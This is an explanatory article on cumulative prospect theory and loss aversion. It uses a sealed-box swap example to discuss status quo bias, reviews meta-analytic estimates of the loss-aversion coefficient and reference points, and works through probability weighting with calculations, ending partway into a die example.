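# Cumulative prospect theory and the preference for the status quo in sequential risky choice

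## The question: keep an option or exchange it

Cumulative prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. It holds that people judge options by gains and losses from a starting level, called the reference point, rather than by the total wealth each option would leave them with. A loss weighs more with them than a gain of the same size. If a person treats an option they already hold as the reference point, the theory predicts that they will refuse to exchange it for an equally good option, and sometimes for a better one. Expected utility theory, the older standard account of choice under risk, gives no reason for such a refusal.

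### Two sealed boxes

A game host puts 100 euros into one of two identical boxes and leaves the other empty, then seals both and shuffles them until nobody can tell which is which. The host gives Anna one of the boxes and, before she opens it, offers to exchange it for the other.

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Each box is a lottery that pays 100 euros with probability ½ and nothing with probability ½. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so each box has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 euros. The two boxes never pay the same amount, because one is full and the other is empty.

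| Where the money is | Anna keeps her box | Anna swaps | Anna swaps and gets a 1-euro bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the box she holds | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| In the other box | 0 | 100 | 101 |

Few people judge a gamble by its expected value alone; plenty would take a sure 40 euros over Anna's box. Expected utility theory makes room for this. It is the theory that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted utility of final wealth, where a utility function u gives the worth to the person of each level of wealth. If w is the money Anna has apart from the box, her two options come to:

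- Keep: ½ u(w + 100) + ½ u(w)
- Swap: ½ u(w) + ½ u(w + 100)

These are the same two terms in a different order, so Anna is indifferent between the boxes, whatever the shape of u. Caution makes both boxes worth less to her, but by the same amount. Suppose she has no other money and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Each box then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure 25 euros. She would sell her box for 30 euros, but she still has no reason to prefer one box to the other.

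The result does not depend on there being only two boxes. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2009), in *Endowment effects?*, derived it for the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which a contestant holds a sealed box with an unknown prize and may get the chance to exchange it for another sealed box. Let N boxes remain, with prizes x₁ to x_N. A contestant who keeps her box gets each prize with probability 1/N. If she swaps, she cannot get the prize in her old box, but she does not know which prize that is, so the calculation has to average over all the possibilities:

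(1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} u(w + x_j) ] = (1/N) Σᵢ u(w + xᵢ)

Each prize appears N − 1 times in the double sum on the left, once for every other prize that her old box might have held. This cancels the factor 1/(N − 1) and leaves the expected utility of keeping the box. With three boxes, for instance, there are six equally likely pairs of old and new prizes, and each prize is the new one in two of them.

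All this assumes that the offer carries no information. If the host knew where the money was and offered swaps mainly to people with full boxes, Anna should refuse according to expected utility theory.

Exact indifference is hard to test because it is compatible with any choice. Anna can keep her box or swap it without violating expected utility theory. But if the host adds 1 euro for swapping, the theory requires her to swap, as does any theory in which people prefer a better chance of more money. Swapping now gives her a half chance of 101 euros and otherwise 1 euro, while keeping gives her a half chance of 100 euros and otherwise nothing. In the square-root example, swapping raises her expected utility from 5 to about 5.52. The size of the bonus does not matter as long as it outweighs the trouble of swapping.

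So if Anna refuses to exchange her box even when offered a bonus, her choice counts against expected utility theory, and if she agrees to exchange it without a bonus, her choice counts against a theory on which she strictly prefers the box she has.

### Holding an option and owning a thing

The box in Anna's hands is her status quo, the option a person already holds or will have if they do nothing. Nearly every real decision includes one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) pointed out that the status quo has no role in the standard model of rational choice. In that model, only features that matter to a person's preferences should affect the choice, so an option's label and its place on the list should make no difference. In a long questionnaire of hypothetical decisions, they found that people chose an option more often because it was the status quo,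 and they called this pattern status quo bias.

The endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, is closely related. The economist Richard Thaler named it in 1980. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, illustrate it with an economist who had bought Bordeaux at 10 dollars a bottle before the auction price rose to 200. He occasionally drank some of the wine, but would neither sell a bottle at the auction price nor buy another.

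They also report an experiment that isolates the effect of ownership better than the wine example does. The experimenters divided 77 students at random into three groups. Sellers received a university coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at the same prices. Choosers received nothing and chose, at each price, between getting a mug and getting that sum of money. The median seller wanted 7.12 dollars for the mug, the median chooser switched to the money at 3.12 dollars, and the median buyer would pay 2.87 dollars. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, without spending their own money. They differed only in whether they already owned the mug, and owning it more than doubled the median price.

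Status quo bias concerns what people choose, while the endowment effect concerns how much they value a thing, and one can occur without the other. A person may stay with a default insurance policy without feeling any ownership of it. Even with goods, ownership may make a thing painful to give up more than it makes it attractive. The 1991 article describes a study by George Loewenstein and Kahneman in which half of a class received pens and the other half received a token for an unspecified gift. Later, 56 percent of the pen owners chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24 percent of the others, although the owners had not rated pens as any more attractive. This result fits loss aversion, in which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, better than it fits the idea that owning a pen makes people like pens more.

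### A fresh choice, an exchange offer and a series of offers

Anna could face a choice between the same two boxes in three ways. In a fresh choice, she holds neither box and picks one. In an exchange offer, she already owns one box and decides whether to exchange it for the other. In a series of offers, the host asks again after each answer, perhaps opening other boxes first, and Anna holds whichever box she last took or kept.

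Expected utility theory treats these cases alike, because both offer the same levels of final wealth with the same probabilities. A theory built on a reference point can distinguish them, because in a fresh choice the person does not yet have either box to lose. There is a little evidence that people feel the difference. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, gave students lottery tickets in class and then offered to exchange them. When some students sat out of reach, the experimenter handed one student a bunch of tickets to pass along the row, and the students did not seem to care who got which. Bar-Hillel and Neter call this anecdotal and did not test it, but it is what one would expect if people stop being indifferent when a ticket becomes theirs.

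The theory predicts that Anna and Ben will each refuse to trade, whichever box the host deals them. If Anna holds the first box and Ben the second, their refusals could reflect different preferences. But a fixed ranking of the boxes cannot explain why the same person would also refuse if the boxes had been dealt the other way round.

Refusing to swap can cost Anna more when the host makes a series of offers. Suppose he pays her 1 euro for every swap and makes ten offers. An expected-utility maximizer accepts all ten and ends up with 10 euros and a box as good as the one she started with. If Anna judges each offer on its own and refuses each time, she gives up the 10 euros. After two swaps she would have had her original box back and 2 euros, whichever box held the money. Whether she sees this depends on whether she considers the offers one at a time or together. How quickly a newly accepted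 box becomes her reference point also matters.

### Where prospect theory came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between the normative and descriptive uses of expected utility theory. The normative theory concerns how people should choose, but classical economists often also used it to describe how people do choose. Only the descriptive use matters for Anna's box. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) attacked that use in *Prospect Theory*, using a series of hypothetical choices in which people's answers violated the rules of expected utility theory. They proposed replacing it with a value function over gains and losses and a rule that distorts probabilities.

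The 1979 theory transformed the probability of each outcome separately. As a result, it could rank one lottery above another that gave at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some. It was also hard to extend to lotteries with many outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fixed both problems by transforming cumulative probabilities instead, such as the probability of winning at least a given amount.

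Tversky and Kahneman also listed the findings that any descriptive theory would have to account for. People choose differently when the same problem is described in terms of losses rather than gains. Equal changes in probability do not have equal effects, so a change from 0.99 to 1.00 affects people more than a change from 0.10 to 0.11. People often prefer to bet on matters they know about. They take risks for a small chance of a large prize and to avoid a sure loss. Losses also affect them more than gains do, and Tversky and Kahneman thought this difference was far too large to be explained by differences in wealth.

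Blavatskyy and Pogrebna later deduced a prediction about swapping one lottery for an identical one, which these findings do not address. They argue that under cumulative prospect theory a contestant should always reject the exchange, because an upward change and an equally large downward change are equally likely and the downward one hurts more. They derive this both for a single offer and for a contestant who thinks ahead to later offers. On their analysis, regret theory, another rival to expected utility theory, predicts exact indifference, because the regret of having swapped away the better box balances the regret of having kept the worse one.

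The deduction needs an assumption that the 1992 theory does not supply. Tversky and Kahneman took the neutral outcome as given and admitted that they had no formal theory of how people frame a decision. If Anna measures gains and losses from the money she had before the game, both boxes offer the same half chance of gaining 100 euros, and cumulative prospect theory, like expected utility theory, predicts that she will be indifferent. She refuses to exchange only if she measures from the box itself, with its unknown contents. The box is then an uncertain reference point, meaning one that is itself a lottery. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008) later rebuilt the theory to allow for such reference points in *Third-generation prospect theory*.

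Whether people refuse to exchange also matters for the theory's general standing. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) observe that cumulative prospect theory has kept its status in the field even though a growing number of choice problems contradict it.

### Why identical lotteries make a clean test

Most refusals to change have a rational explanation, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe several. Switching can take effort or money, which is why a less efficient typewriter keyboard remains in use despite better ones. Experience with one option can also make it the safer choice. If two brands look equally good and the first one a shopper tries proves reliable, it is sensible to stick with it, even though the first pick was arbitrary. Or the person may have already analyzed the decision and see no reason to do it again.

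Goods such as mugs add further complications. Some economists objected that sellers in the early experiments may have named high prices out of a bargaining habit that works well enough in ordinary markets. People may also keep a mug because they like mugs.

Hardly any of these explanations apply when the two options are identical lotteries. Anna cannot prefer one sealed box to the other on grounds of taste, quality or expected value, because the boxes do not differ in any of these. Holding her box has taught her nothing about its contents. She has almost nothing to analyse, and she has no occasion to bargain because a straight swap does not require her to name a price. If the effort of swapping is a concern, the experimenter can offer a small bonus to compensate for it.

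Identical pens would also pass all of these checks, but the theory's treatment of losses would have no role, because two pens of the same model are worth the same whatever happens and a person who exchanges one for the other loses nothing. Two lottery tickets are equally good only before the draw. Bar-Hillel and Neter emphasize this difference: an owner can easily imagine exchanging her ticket and then seeing it win while the new one does not, which would be a loss to her, whereas if she kept her ticket and the other one won, she would only have missed a gain. In Anna's table, the bonus makes swapping the better lottery, but she still ends up 99 euros worse off if the money was in her own box.

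Anna may still refuse to swap for reasons other than loss aversion. She may believe, against the odds, that her box is the lucky one, or suspect that a host who pays people to swap knows something. She may also expect to blame herself more for giving away the 100 euros than for failing to pick them up, a difference that regret theory leaves out because it treats both kinds of regret the same way. A refusal for any of these reasons would look the same as one due to loss aversion, so experimenters have to separate them by varying the offer or asking people what they believe.

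## How the theory values gains and losses from a reference point

How firmly loss aversion should hold Anna to her box depends on the value function, written v, which gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman fitted one to the hypothetical choices of 25 graduate students, each of whom sat through three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of 25 dollars. The median of each parameter across the students gives this function:

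- v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The multiplier 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, lambda (λ). The theory's standard parameters also include two numbers for the weighting of probabilities.

| Change from the reference point | Subjective value |
|---|---|
| Gain of 100 euros | 57.5 |
| Gain of 50 euros | 31.3 |
| No change | 0 |
| Loss of 50 euros | −70.4 |
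| Loss of 100 euros | −129.5 |

The first of the function's three properties is reference dependence. A woman who finds 50 euros gets 31.3 units of value from them, however much she has in the bank. But if she expects a bonus of 100 euros and receives 50, she may treat the result as a loss of 50 euros, which has a value of −70.4.

Diminishing sensitivity means that a euro matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. The first 50 euros gained add 31.3 units of value, and the next 50 add only 26.3. Losing the first 50 euros subtracts 70.4 units, and losing the next 50 subtracts 59.1. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. If we weight a 50 percent chance as exactly one half, a 50 percent chance of winning 100 euros is worth 28.8, less than the 31.3 of a sure 50. A 50 percent chance of losing 100 is worth −64.7, which is better than the −70.4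 of a sure loss of 50. Kahneman and Tversky found this reversal in their 1979 questions, as Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022) recount in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*. Given a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 80 percent of respondents took the sure sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent took the gamble.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, found diminishing sensitivity in the mean of 812 estimates from 166 papers. But it is far from universal, especially for losses. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reports that 24 percent of the loss estimates in that meta-analysis have an exponent of 1 or more, against 14 percent of the gain estimates. Diminishing sensitivity may also be confined to choices that involve risk. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in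 *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, had the same people choose between lotteries over two consumer goods and between sure bundles of them. In the lotteries, they avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, as the theory predicts. If sensitivity to losses also diminished in riskless choice, people who had to give things up should have preferred to keep all of one good rather than some of each, but they preferred the mixture, as they did for gains.

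The third property is loss aversion. Because both exponents are 0.88, a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as an equal gain at every stake. The best evidence for loss aversion in the 1992 experiment comes from a pair of questions. In the first, the students compared an even chance of losing 20 or winning 50 dollars with an even chance of losing 50 or winning some larger sum, and named the sum that made the two equally attractive. The median was 112 dollars, so they wanted 62 dollars more in winnings to make up for 30 dollars more in losses. The second question raised every given amount by 70 dollars, which turned all the losses into gains, and the students wanted only 29 dollars more to make up for the same 30-dollar difference. A theory based on wealth alone cannot easily explain this result, because an extra 70 dollars hardly changes anyone's total wealth.

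The standard parameters somewhat overstate the loss aversion these students showed in the simplest questions. If both outcomes of a coin toss are weighted equally, the value function implies that a person needs a possible gain of $251 to accept a possible loss of $100, but the median student asked for $202. The function also implies the same ratio of gain to loss at all stakes, whereas the students' ratio fell from 2.44 for a loss of $25 to 1.87 for a loss of $150.

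### Which bets a loss-averse person refuses

Economists define loss aversion in several ways, and a person can satisfy one definition and fail another. In *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) state four of these definitions in terms of fair bets, which have an expected value of zero. In the table, x and y are positive amounts, v′ is the slope of the value function, and each outcome is weighted by its actual probability.

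| Definition | Condition | What the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bet aversion | v(x) + v(−x) < 0 for every x | Every even chance of winning or losing the same sum |
| Increasing symmetric bet aversion | v(x) + v(−x) < v(y) + v(−y) whenever x > y | The same bets, and she dislikes them more as the stakes grow |
| Neilson's weak loss aversion | v(x)/x ≤ −v(−y)/y for every x and y | Every fair bet with one gain and one loss, even if the two differ in size (or she is just indifferent) |
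| Neilson's strong loss aversion | v′(x) ≤ v′(−y) for every x and y | The same bets as under the weak form, and any fair widening of a bet she already has |

A bet that wins 300 euros with probability ¼ and loses 100 with probability ¾ is fair. Symmetric bet aversion does not apply to it because the two amounts differ, but Neilson's weak form of loss aversion does. It requires that, on average, each euro of a gain is worth no more than each euro of a loss. A fair bet's expected gain in euros equals its expected loss, so under this condition the bet cannot have a positive value.

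The strong form compares slopes instead of averages. Every additional euro of loss, however deep the loss already is, must hurt at least as much as any additional euro of gain pleases. This implies the weak form. It also implies that a person who already faces a bet will not want to increase both the gain and the loss on fair terms.

The standard value function satisfies both symmetric definitions but neither of Neilson's. Consider a fair bet that wins 1 euro with probability 1000/1001 and loses 1,000 euros with probability 1/1001. The function gives the gain a value of 1 and the loss a value of −982, so the bet's expected value under the function is slightly positive. Judged by the value function alone, the person accepts it. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a loss of 1,000 euros is only about 437 times as bad as a loss of 1 euro. In a fair bet, this effect outweighs a λ of 2.25 once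 the loss is more than about 860 times the gain. Vaidanis and Kountouris make the more general point that Neilson's definitions do not fit a value function that levels off for large losses. In the full theory, the weighting function gives the tiny probability of the loss more weight, and the person refuses the bet.

The loss-aversion coefficient λ can be misleading because its size depends on the unit of money when gains and losses have different exponents. With exponents of 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, a person whose λ is 2 in euros has a λ of about 3.2 in cents, even though her choices are the same. Many researchers avoid this problem by assuming the same exponent for both.

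The mildest of the four definitions is enough to imply that Anna should refuse a plain swap of her box. Measured from the box she holds, swapping is a symmetric bet, with an even chance of leaving her 100 euros better or worse off. A 1-euro bonus changes this to a gain of 101 or a loss of 99. That bet is better than fair, so none of the four definitions settles whether she should refuse it, and the answer depends on how large λ is.

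### How large loss aversion is, and in whom

Researchers still often cite 2.25 as the typical loss aversion coefficient, although it comes from 25 students and Tversky and Kahneman did not report how much the students differed. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At that mean, and with the exponent still at 0.88, a person would need an even chance of gaining about 214 euros to accept an even chance of losing 100.

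The median raw estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient is 1.69, according to the 2021 working paper of the same title. In 85 cases, a study reported both the mean and the median of its subjects' coefficients. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, partly because a few people are extremely loss-averse. Reporting the mean instead of the median can therefore double the apparent size of the effect.

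Narrower reviews have found weaker loss aversion. Brown and colleagues cite a review of consumer brand choice that found a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between estimates. They also cite Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, who fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory to the raw data from 17 articles on lotteries that mix gains and losses. Their estimate was 1.31, which lowers the gain needed to offset a loss of 100 euros to about 136 euros. Using one model has the advantage of removing differences that come only from the choice of formula, but it left them with 19 estimates, compared with Brown and colleagues' 607.

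The average λ can also be above 1 when many people are gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses and have a λ below 1. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured this in three ways. In the first, 500 students said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, and others were decided by a coin toss between a high and a low rate with the same average. A loss-averse person works less when the rate is uncertain, because the low rate would feel like a loss, while a gain-seeking person works more. Of the 453 students whose λ could be estimated, 71 percent were estimated to be loss-averse and 29 percent gain-seeking, with a median λ of 1.66.

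These shares are uncertain because the estimates for half of the students were too imprecise to distinguish them from people who weigh gains and losses equally. Only 39 percent were significantly loss-averse, and 11 percent were significantly gain-seeking.

The same students also chose between lotteries and sure amounts, and 28 percent were gain-seeking by that measure. But these were mostly not the students who were gain-seeking about work, and the correlation between a student's λ for work and her λ for lotteries was only 0.09. A person's loss aversion in one kind of decision is therefore a poor predictor of her behavior in another, which makes it harder to use a separate test to predict who will refuse a swap.

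The third measure came from a separate experiment with 1,024 people in Bonn, who each received one of two objects and rated both. People who rated their own object unusually highly counted as loss-averse. Here too, Campos-Mercade and colleagues classify about a quarter as gain-seeking. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same data, put the share at 38 percent. The estimated spread of λ depends heavily on an assumption about how often people rate two objects equally, so the exact share deserves little weight. The classification still predicted what participants did when they later received a different object and could exchange it. Those classified as loss-averse tended to keep it, and those classified as gain-seeking tended to trade it.

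Students may be unusually loss-averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered real gambles to 3,000 people in three representative US surveys. About half were loss-tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that could lose money and would do so on average, whereas earlier laboratory work and the experts they consulted suggested that 70 to 90 percent of people are loss-averse. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this, because Chapman and colleagues report in the published version (2025) that these attitudes were about as stable over time as risk aversion, and that loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks.

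### Does loss aversion depend on the setting?

Some psychologists doubt that λ is a fixed trait. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe experiments by Walasek and Stewart in which loss aversion appeared when gains ran up to 40 dollars and losses up to 20, and disappeared when both covered the same range. Walasek and Stewart think that people judge a sum by its rank among the other sums they have seen. A loss of 15 dollars ranks near the top of losses that run up to 20, while a gain of 15 ranks in the lower half of gains that run up to 40. The effect is small but robust, and it casts doubt on the standard estimates because experimenters who expect a λ of about 2 have good reason to offer gains twice as large as the losses.

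Ert and Erev found that loss aversion is unlikely to appear when people receive feedback on their decisions or when the status quo is safe. Yechiam and Hochman reviewed 24 studies that used even chances of winning or losing the same amount, and only four found loss-averse choices. Need can also lead people to prefer a gamble to a sure gain. A person who must have 10,000 euros for urgent medical treatment may well prefer a 10 percent chance of that sum to a certain 2,000, which would not pay for the treatment.

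People who pay more attention to losses do not necessarily avoid them. Lejarraga and Hertwig report an experiment that recorded how long each of 166 participants looked at every piece of information. About 94 percent spent more time on losses than on gains, but only 40 percent were loss-averse in their choices.

Losses can outweigh gains slightly even without a reference point. A person with square-root utility and 1,000 euros loses 1.62 units of utility when she loses 100 euros and gains 1.54 when she wins 100, a ratio of only 1.05. Expected utility theory can therefore explain a slight reluctance to take an even bet at these stakes, but not the much stronger reluctance that a ratio of 2.25 would produce.

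Defenders of loss aversion can reply that researchers have found it in almost every setting they have studied. In the data of Brown and colleagues, 94 percent of the estimates are above 1. The estimates come from 71 countries and regions and from laboratories, field experiments, surveys and game shows. Of the 398 estimates of at least 1 with a known or reconstructed margin of error, 305 differ significantly from 1. Few features of a study's design substantially changed the mean, and the estimates show no clear trend over 30 years.

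This is a good answer to the claim that loss aversion is a fallacy, but a weaker one to the claim that loss aversion depends on the range of gains and losses, because an average over all designs can hide what happens in one of them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that Yechiam and Zeif re-analyzed the same data and found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering. Anna's swap is an even chance of gaining or losing 100 euros, so this estimate is the closest to her case. If it is right, loss aversion alone should make her only slightly reluctant, and a modest bonus should persuade her.

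### Where the reference point lies

All these estimates depend on a reference point, which the theory does not supply, so researchers have to assume one. Most have chosen the simplest, zero. Of the 522 estimates for which Brown and colleagues recorded the reference point, 394 put it at zero, 60 at the subject's status quo and 18 at an expectation. The assumption affects the results. A lottery that pays either 20 or 80 euros contains no loss if the reference point is zero, but a loss of 30 euros if the person was expecting 50.

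In the Bonn experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested whether people's reference point is the status quo or their expectations. In some sessions, participants who chose to keep their object still faced a 50 percent chance that a draw would force them to exchange it. If the reference point is the object in hand, this risk should not affect their choice. If it is what they expect to end up with, a loss-averse person should become more willing to trade, because agreeing to the exchange removes the risk of an unwanted one. A gain-seeking person should become less willing.

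Goette and colleagues had already found that the threat of a forced exchange made loss-averse participants more willing to trade and gain-seeking ones less. These opposite responses left practically no effect on average, which taken alone would seem to favor the status quo as the reference point. The transcription experiment gave a more mixed result. Students offered to do about 26 percent more work when they had a high chance of receiving 20 dollars however much they did than when they had a low chance. The increase was larger for the more loss-averse, as the expectations account predicts, but gain-seeking students also tended to work more, although the account predicts they should work less. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter but are probably not the only influence, and they list the status quo among the other possibilities.

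Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) inferred the reference point from people's choices. They had 139 people make 70 choices each, for real money, between lotteries with several outcomes. They fitted a model with six candidate rules for the reference point and identified the rule that best explained each person's choices. The two most common were the status quo and a security level, the most a person can guarantee herself through her choice of lottery. They found little support for expectations as the reference point. This does not flatly contradict the Bonn result, because Campos-Mercade and colleagues deliberately changed people's expectations, while Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu inferred them from the lotteries on offer.

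Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, re-analyzed these choices to see whether a few simple rules, such as avoiding regret or going by the most likely payoff, could account for them better than a full model. For each person, he measured how far such rules could explain the choices and checked whether a fitted model would have produced the same degree of regularity. Cumulative prospect theory in its ordinary form failed this check for 14 percent of the 139 subjects, while the model with six possible reference points failed for only two of them (1.4 percent). At the 5 percent level Seror used, chance alone would produce about seven failures, so letting people differ in their reference points removes nearly all the evidence against the theory in these data. But it also makes the model more flexible and therefore harder to reject.

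The subjects of Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu held no lottery when they chose, so their status quo was the money they had before choosing. Anna is indifferent between her boxes if she measures gains and losses from that status quo. She is also indifferent if she measures them from the security level, because the worst outcome of either box is zero. Since no subject held a lottery, the experiment cannot show whether receiving a box would make that box her reference point.

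## How cumulative weighting turns probabilities into decision weights

The value function gives the worth of each gain or loss by itself. To value a whole lottery, prospect theory multiplies each of those values by a decision weight and adds the results, whereas expected utility theory uses the probability itself. Decision weights usually differ from probabilities because people give a 1 percent chance more than 1 percent of the weight they give a certainty, and a 90 percent chance less than 90 percent of it. The 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory derive the weights differently, and the 1979 method can rank a worse lottery above a better one.

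### The flaw in the 1979 version

Raffle ticket A pays 100 euros with probability 0.1. Ticket B pays 100 euros with probability 0.05 and 99 euros with probability 0.05. Both pay nothing otherwise. Ticket B is ticket A with one euro taken off half of the winning draws, so nobody who sees this would prefer B. Ticket A stochastically dominates ticket B because it is just as likely to pay at least 99 euros and more likely to pay 100.

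The 1979 theory weights each outcome by its own probability. With the 1992 estimates, a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.186 and a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 0.132, so the tickets come to:

- Ticket A: 0.186 × 57.5 = 10.7
- Ticket B: 0.132 × 57.5 + 0.132 × 57.0 = 15.1

Splitting one 10 percent chance into two 5 percent chances raises the total weight from 0.19 to 0.26, which affects ticket B's value far more than the missing euro does. Ticket B would still rank above ticket A even if its two prizes fell to 69 and 68 euros.

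Kahneman and Tversky knew about this problem in 1979, and they assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before weighing anything. Bernheim and Sprenger say in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020) that most economists find this fix ad hoc and that applications rarely use it.

The error grows with the number of outcomes. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) describes a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes, all a fraction of a cent above 1 euro. Each prize has a probability of 1 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance of winning nothing. Separate weighting gives each prize a weight of about 0.055, so the weights add up to about 5.5. Under this weighting, the lottery is worth as much as a sure 6.90 euros, more than six times its largest prize.

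### Weighting the chance of doing at least as well

Cumulative prospect theory transforms the probability of winning at least a given sum. On ticket B, the probability of winning at least 100 euros is 0.05, which is transformed to 0.132, and the probability of winning at least 99 euros is 0.1, which is transformed to 0.186. The 100-euro prize gets a weight of 0.132, and the 99-euro prize gets the difference between the two transformed values, about 0.055 (calculated from unrounded values). Together the two prizes have a weight of 0.186, the same as the single prize on ticket A. Ticket B is now worth 10.69 and ticket A 10.72, so the better ticket has the higher value.

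To see why this always works, think of a lottery as built up in layers. Both tickets give a 0.1 chance of at least 99 euros. They differ only in the last euro, which ticket A adds with probability 0.1 and ticket B with probability 0.05. If w+ is the weighting function for gains, their values are:

- Ticket A: w+(0.1) × v(99) + w+(0.1) × [v(100) − v(99)]
- Ticket B: w+(0.1) × v(99) + w+(0.05) × [v(100) − v(99)]

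Ticket A has the higher value whatever the exact shapes of w+ and v, as long as w+ rises with probability and v rises with money. A dominating lottery has at least as high a probability on every layer, so its value is never lower. Wakker's lottery of 99 prizes is worth about 0.90 euros under this rule.

Tversky and Kahneman took the idea of cumulative weighting from the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler, who had proposed it independently in the 1980s. They acknowledged that their 1992 theory cannot explain why people sometimes choose a dominated lottery when the dominance is hard to see.

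### The procedure and the formula

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Write every outcome as a gain or loss from the reference point, and rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. Split the list at the reference point. An outcome equal to the reference point has a value of zero and drops out.
3. For each gain, add up the probabilities of that gain and all larger gains. For each loss, add up the probabilities of that loss and all larger losses.
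4. Apply w+ to the totals for gains and w−, the weighting function for losses, to the totals for losses.
5. Take differences. The weight of a gain is its transformed total minus that of the next larger gain, and the weight of a loss is its transformed total minus that of the next larger loss. The best gain and the worst loss have nothing to subtract.
6. Multiply each outcome's value by its weight and add up the results.

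Tversky and Kahneman used the same formula for both weighting functions, with a different parameter in each:

- w+(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)
- w−(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

| Probability p | w+(p), gains | w−(p), losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |

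Both functions lie above the actual probability when it is small and below it when it is large, crossing at about 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, the same principle that makes the value function curve. Probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty, and a change matters less the farther it is from either. Raising the chance of a gain from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.186 to the weight and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.288, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.052.

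The formula was chosen for convenience. It has one parameter and fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but it is less reliable outside that range. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether, so the first row of the table is less trustworthy than the others.

Cumulative prospect theory works inward from the best and worst outcomes because the estimated weight of an even chance was below one half, for both gains and losses, for all 25 students in the 1992 experiment. Earlier rank-dependent models can't fit this result. They have no reference point and cumulate losses from the best outcome downward, which implies that w−(p) equals 1 − w+(1 − p). If an even chance of a gain gets a weight below one half, an even chance of a loss must then get a weight above one half.

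### A worked example

Suppose someone offers Anna a gamble that pays 100 euros with probability 0.1, pays 50 euros with probability 0.4, and costs her 50 euros with probability 0.5. Its expected value is 10 + 20 − 25 = 5 euros. Anna measures gains and losses from the money she has now, so turning the gamble down has a value of zero.

| Outcome | Cumulative probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
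|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 0.1 | w+(0.1) = 0.186 | 57.5 | 10.7 |
| +50 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | w+(0.5) − w+(0.1) = 0.421 − 0.186 = 0.234 | 31.3 | 7.3 |
| −50 | 0.5 | w−(0.5) = 0.454 | −70.4 | −31.9 |

(The entries come from unrounded figures, so the last digit may be off by one.)

The total is 10.7 + 7.3 − 31.9 = −13.9, so Anna keeps her status quo, although the gamble would make her 5 euros richer on average. The gamble is about as bad for her as a sure loss of 7.90 euros.

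The three weights add to 0.875. In a lottery with only gains or only losses, the weights always add to 1, but in a mixed lottery the total can be higher or lower because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

Anna refuses the gamble because of loss aversion. If losses counted no more than gains, the gamble would be worth +3.9 and she would take it. Probability weighting makes the gamble slightly more attractive, mainly by nearly doubling the weight of the 100-euro prize. With plain probabilities in place of decision weights, the gamble would be worth −16.9. The two effects balance when λ is about 1.27, which is within the range of published estimates, so a person with mild loss aversion might accept or refuse.

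Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the procedure with a roll of a die. The player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each outcome has a probability of one sixth, or 0.167, but with the standard parameters the decision weights are far from equal.

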